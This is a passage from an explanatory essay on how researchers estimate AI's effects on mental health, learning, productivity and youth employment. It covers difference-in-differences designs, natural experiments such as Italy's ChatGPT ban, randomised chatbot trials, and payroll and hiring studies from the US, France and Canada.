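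The answer is right only if distress in the first province would also have risen by four points without the chatbot. This assumption is called parallel trends. The groups can start at different levels, as they do here, as long as they would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot. If a factory closure would have raised distress in the first province by five points anyway, the chatbot's true effect is one point. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but a shock could still have arrived at the same time as the AI.

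*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares courses where students could easily substitute a chatbot's work for their own with courses where they couldn't, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Since then, instructors have changed their AI policies and how they grade. If some instructors replaced essays with supervised exams, grades in their courses would reflect the exams as well as the chatbots. The paper treats such changes as possible ways ChatGPT affected results. That is reasonable for estimating the total effect of ChatGPT's release, but not for estimating how using it affects a student.

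### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used this method to estimate Facebook's effect on students, and their study is a good model for research on AI. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to the general public in September 2006. In between, it reached American colleges at different times (Medical Xpress, 2022), so students at colleges still waiting for it could serve as a comparison group for students at colleges that had just joined.

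The three economists combined the arrival dates with surveys of students' mental health. After Facebook arrived at a college, mental health there got worse relative to colleges without it. The effect was 0.085 standard deviations on an index of symptoms, or about 22% of the average effect of losing a job. Students also became more likely to report that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. Mental health probably got worse because students compared themselves unfavourably with others.

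If students all over the country had become more willing to admit to depression, the change would have affected colleges with and without Facebook alike and cancelled out. A count of news stories or complaints has no comparison group to cancel out such a change. Selective colleges tended to get Facebook first, but any permanent difference between them and other colleges also cancels out. Another cause of distress could produce a false result only if it reached the colleges in roughly the same order as Facebook. That is less likely than a single coincidence of dates, though students' mental health may have been changing differently at selective colleges than at community colleges.

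Because Facebook reached colleges at different times, the simplest version of the method compares some colleges just getting it with colleges that already have it. If the harm grows with time, students at the early colleges are still getting worse, and subtracting their change makes the effect at the late colleges look too small. Newer versions of the method avoid this by using only colleges that Facebook hasn't yet reached as the comparison.

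*thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes the study as one of the few in its field whose design may support causal conclusions. Much of the other evidence consists of charts of national trends with a vertical line marking when a technology arrived. A chart of AI incidents with a line at the release of ChatGPT is no better as causal evidence. The post also notes that "social media" in this study means thefacebook, as the site was then called. Students used it on computers, without today's ranked feeds, so the estimate doesn't apply to TikTok, and even less to chatbots.

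### Italy's ChatGPT ban and other interruptions

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April. People in other European countries kept their access, so economists soon used the ban as a natural experiment. The three papers described here all measured the output of programmers on GitHub, which records who did what and when, and none measured harm to users.

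In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days after the country banned ChatGPT, then recovered. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), they studied over 36,000 programmers and found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less routine work done. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared Italian developers with those in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban, and estimated that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4%.

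A halving of output is far too large to come from losing a four-month-old tool that many programmers didn't yet use. Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute it to time spent getting around the block. In the first working week, the share of Google searches in Italy for VPNs, which hide a user's location, was 20.6 percentage points higher than expected. The early drop therefore mostly reflects the disruption caused by the ban.

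Evasion also shrinks the estimated effect for the rest of the month. If 40% of Italian users found a way back to ChatGPT, a true effect of 10% would look like one of 6%. GitHub users in the comparison countries may also differ from Italy's in ways that bias the result, as *Beyond Code* acknowledges.

Outages make cleaner natural experiments, since nobody chooses when they happen and few people can prepare. In 2024, Cheng, Lin and Zhao reported that trading in American shares fell when ChatGPT was down, which suggests that some investors were using it. Researchers might also use outages to test whether people call a helpline more often when their chatbot is unavailable. But outages last only hours, so they can't use them to test whether a year of using a chatbot has made people lonelier.

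Researchers can study the effects of AI when people suddenly gain access to a tool, as well as when they lose it. In October 2022, somebody leaked a powerful image generator. It reached China when the country had no domestic providers of generative AI and foreign ones were hard to access. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) used the leak to study a Chinese marketplace for commissioned art. Average prices fell, but orders and total revenue rose. A count of illustrators' complaints would reflect the lower prices but not the extra customers.

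One of the interruptions most relevant to mental health came in November 2025, when Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its character and companion chatbots, after families had sued over teenagers' deaths. Researchers could compare changes in distress among 16- and 17-year-olds with those among 18- and 19-year-olds. There seems to be no published estimate of this kind, and one would be hard to produce. Some teenagers will have lied about their age or moved to another app. If one teenager in ten used Character.AI and the limit cut serious distress among them by four percentage points, distress among all teenagers would fall by only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error of nearly two points for a survey of 2,000 teenagers. The company knows which users lost access but doesn't have their health records.

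OpenAI created another possible natural experiment in August 2025, when it removed GPT-4o, a model to which many users had become attached, and then restored it within days for paying customers only. Free users could serve as the treated group and paying users as the comparison group, if outcomes in the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026. A study of these removals would measure the effect of losing a chatbot, which may not be the reverse of the effect of getting one, because people can grieve for a companion that was bad for them.

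| Event | Possible comparison group | Outcome analysed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of an image generator, 2022 | Parts of the art market it affected less | Prices, orders and revenue |
| Italy's ChatGPT ban, 2023 | Programmers in other European countries | Coding output |
| ChatGPT outages | The same market when ChatGPT was working | Share trading |
| Removal of GPT-4o, 2025 | Paying users, who got it back | No known estimate of harm |
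| Character.AI's limits, 2025 | Users just over 18 | No known estimate of harm |

### Randomised trials of chatbot use

A trial doesn't rely on the assumption of parallel trends. If a lottery decides who gets a chatbot, the groups differ only by chance at the start, and these differences tend to be smaller in larger groups.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers let randomly chosen students use ChatGPT while learning, then brought students back for a second session without AI. The second session is needed to measure harm because a student may write a better essay with ChatGPT but learn less from writing it, and the first session would show only the better essay.

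Some students who have permission to use ChatGPT won't use it, and some without permission may use it secretly. Simply comparing users with non-users would bring back the original problem, because weaker students may be keener to get help. The researchers instead kept the comparison between the groups that the lottery had created and adjusted for the difference in use:

Effect of use = difference in average outcome / difference in share using AI

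For example, if 70% of the group with permission used ChatGPT, compared with 10% of the other group, and the group with permission scores three points lower on a later test, the estimated effect of use is a loss of 3 / (0.7 − 0.1) = 5 points. The estimate applies to students who used ChatGPT because they had permission, and it assumes that permission affected scores only through use.

In a 2025 trial of chatbots and loneliness from MIT and OpenAI, Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Voice chatbots initially seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank with heavy use. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower emotional dependence.

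People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign how much people used it. Lonely people may have talked to it more. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than using none.

Even the randomised comparisons could have missed effects that matter, because each of the three modes had only about 327 people. Facebook's estimated effect on mental health was 0.085 standard deviations. If one mode worsened loneliness by that much more than another, a simple comparison of the two groups would detect the difference only about one time in five. Adjusting for people's starting scores would improve the odds somewhat.

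The trial also lasted only four weeks. Experiments on vaccine headlines could measure a change in intentions within minutes, but a friendship may take months to weaken. Participants in the trial used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, whereas the people in the worst reported cases often talked to one for hours. Researchers can't ethically assign someone in a suicidal crisis to months of intensive chatbot use, but they could pay randomly chosen heavy users to stop for several months, as others have paid people to deactivate Facebook. This would measure the effect on the people of most concern, if enough of them agreed to take part.

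### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

For job loss, researchers can compare a popular count with better evidence, because payroll firms and governments record employment whether or not anybody blames AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, produces the count by adding up the job cuts that US employers announce and sorting them by the reason given.

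Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) attributes 71,683 planned job cuts to AI since it first appeared as a reason in 2023. About three-quarters of them, 54,694, came in the first 11 months of 2025. These were still under 5% of the 1,170,821 cuts that employers announced in those months (BenefitsPRO, 2025). But in March 2026, AI became the leading reason, with 15,341 cuts, or 25% of the month's total, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*.

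Total announced job cuts did not surge along with the share attributed to AI. The 217,362 cuts announced in the first quarter of 2026 were the lowest first-quarter total since 2022. Andy Challenger of the firm said that, apart from the wave of federal layoffs in 2025, cuts in 2026 were closely following that year's pattern. AI may have caused cuts while other causes faded, but the figures fit equally well with employers giving a new reason for cuts they would have made anyway.

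Employers have good reasons to overstate AI's part in redundancies, because announcing that AI can do the work makes a chief executive sound efficient rather than careless for having hired too many people. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), reports that the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and IT, but adds that companies sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons.

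Companies may also hide AI's role in job cuts to avoid a fight with staff or bad publicity. "Restructuring" was the leading stated reason in November 2025, with 20,217 cuts, and a company that reorganises its departments around AI could honestly cite either restructuring or AI. There is no good estimate of whether companies overstate AI's role more than they hide it.

The count of announced cuts also covers only a small part of job loss. US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, or nearly 19 million in 11 months, so announced cuts amount to about one in 16 of these losses. Small firms seldom announce layoffs. A more serious gap for measuring AI's effects is that employers don't announce decisions not to hire.

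### Payroll and hiring records in three countries

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, split them into five groups, and compared the two most exposed groups with the other three.

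Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11% after November 2022, while employment in the less exposed ones grew by about 10%. The headline figure of 19% is how far employment in the more exposed occupations fell below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers in the same occupations, a second comparison group, had no comparable gap, which makes it less likely that demand for these occupations' products collapsed.

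The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. Separations, which include layoffs and resignations, fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. If AI caused the gap, even a complete and accurate count of layoffs would therefore have missed the main effect.

It is much less certain whether AI caused the fall. In a narrower comparison, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of workers with degrees, the estimate halved to 9.1 points. Further adjustments for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8.0, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A bad job market for graduates could explain the smaller estimates. AI could also explain them if it is best at the kind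 of knowledge that colleges teach, because adjusting for degrees would then remove part of the effect being measured.

Google economists attributed the gap to interest rates (Fortune, 2026). Adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the estimate, however, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. A stronger objection is that more and less exposed occupations had already moved apart during the pandemic, which casts doubt on the assumption of parallel trends. They had returned to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022, but that doesn't prove they would have stayed there. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than at ADP's clients, which tend to be large firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early warning signs, not as estimates of what AI caused.

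In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France, the French central bank, in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues studied permanent contracts. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that between November 2022 and March 2026, hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. Its headline puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. If that figure covers the whole 28% fall, subtracting the 7.5% fall in the least exposed occupations would leave about 55,000.

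Statistics Canada's study, published in late October 2026, found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased separations. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that the hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell less in jobs that AI might replace (from 3.2% to 3.0%) than in jobs with little exposure to AI (from 4.0% to 3.3%).

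| | United States | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 22–25 | 21–29 | 15–29 |
| Source | Payroll records | Administrative records | Household survey |
| Outcome | Number employed | Permanent hires | Hiring rate |
| Change in more exposed jobs | −11% | −28% | −6.3% |
| Change in less exposed jobs | +10% | −7.5% | −17.5% |
| Difference-in-differences | −21 points | −20.5 points | +11 points |

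The American and French results are almost identical only by coincidence, because the American result is for the number of people in jobs and the French result is for the number entering them. Departures in France also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. In an occupation with 1,000 young workers, where 200 used to join and 200 to leave each year, these changes would mean 144 joining and 154 leaving. Employment would fall by only 1% a year despite the 28% fall in hiring. This helps explain why Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. For young people looking for a first job, however, the fall in hiring matters more than total employment.

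Canada's result has the opposite sign, but it depends heavily on the starting point. Statistics Canada compared the six months before August 2026 with the six months before November 2022, when shops and restaurants may still have been hiring unusually fast after the pandemic. If the normal hiring rate in low-exposure jobs was 3.5% instead of 4.0%, it fell by only 0.2 points, the same as in the jobs that AI might replace. The study's co-author Tahsin Mehdi pointed out that tariffs and sharp changes in immigration also affected the Canadian job market. He also warned against blaming AI for the fall in coding-intensive jobs, where hiring rates had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021 and firms may have hired too many people.

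The Bank of Canada, using the same labour force survey, got a result closer to the American one. It found that unemployed people's chances of finding work had declined in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, while separations had stayed about equal. But it measured the change since 2019, so some of the decline may have come before ChatGPT. It also measured job finding among unemployed people, while Statistics Canada calculated hiring rates for employees. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment up to December 2025 had generally grown regardless of exposure.

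The studies also cover different age groups. Canada's includes 15-year-olds with weekend jobs, while the American study covers only full-time workers just out of college or a few years into a job. An effect on junior programmers could easily disappear in the broader group. Together, the studies make it fairly likely that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in some American and French occupations, and unlikely that it had caused mass unemployment by mid-2026. Challenger's count of 54,694 would have been weak evidence for either conclusion.

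### Few clean shocks, spillovers and rare harms

AI products seldom spread in stages, as Facebook did across colleges. OpenAI released ChatGPT in most of the world on the same day, and a new model can replace an old one for every user within hours. Researchers therefore have to compare people or occupations with more and less exposure to AI, and their results depend on how well they estimate that exposure. AI companies could help by launching risky features in randomly chosen regions first and giving independent researchers the dates. They already test many features on random groups of users but mostly keep the results private.

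Effects can also spill over to the comparison group. In the American payroll data, some young people who couldn't find an exposed job probably took a less exposed one. Each of them lowers employment in exposed jobs and raises it in less exposed jobs, so the gap grows by more than the number of jobs lost. In the extreme case, if all the 10% growth in less exposed jobs came from such people, employment in exposed jobs would be 11% below its level without AI, not 19%. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%.

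Spillovers can also hide harm. If one school blocks "nudification" apps but students at a neighbouring school use them on its pupils, the two schools may show similar levels of harm. A trial that randomly assigned the apps to individual students would be even worse at detecting the harm, because the victims may not be the users.

Rare harms are the hardest to detect with any of these designs. If a chatbot raised the monthly risk of a psychotic crisis from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, a one-month trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. No chatbot trial has been nearly that large.

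Even a nationwide ban may not be enough to reveal an effect on suicides. About 4,000 people a year die by suicide in Italy, or roughly 310 in four weeks, and chance can easily move a four-week total by 35 in either direction. If ChatGPT had been causing 1% of these deaths, Italy's four-week ban would have prevented about three, too few to distinguish from chance.
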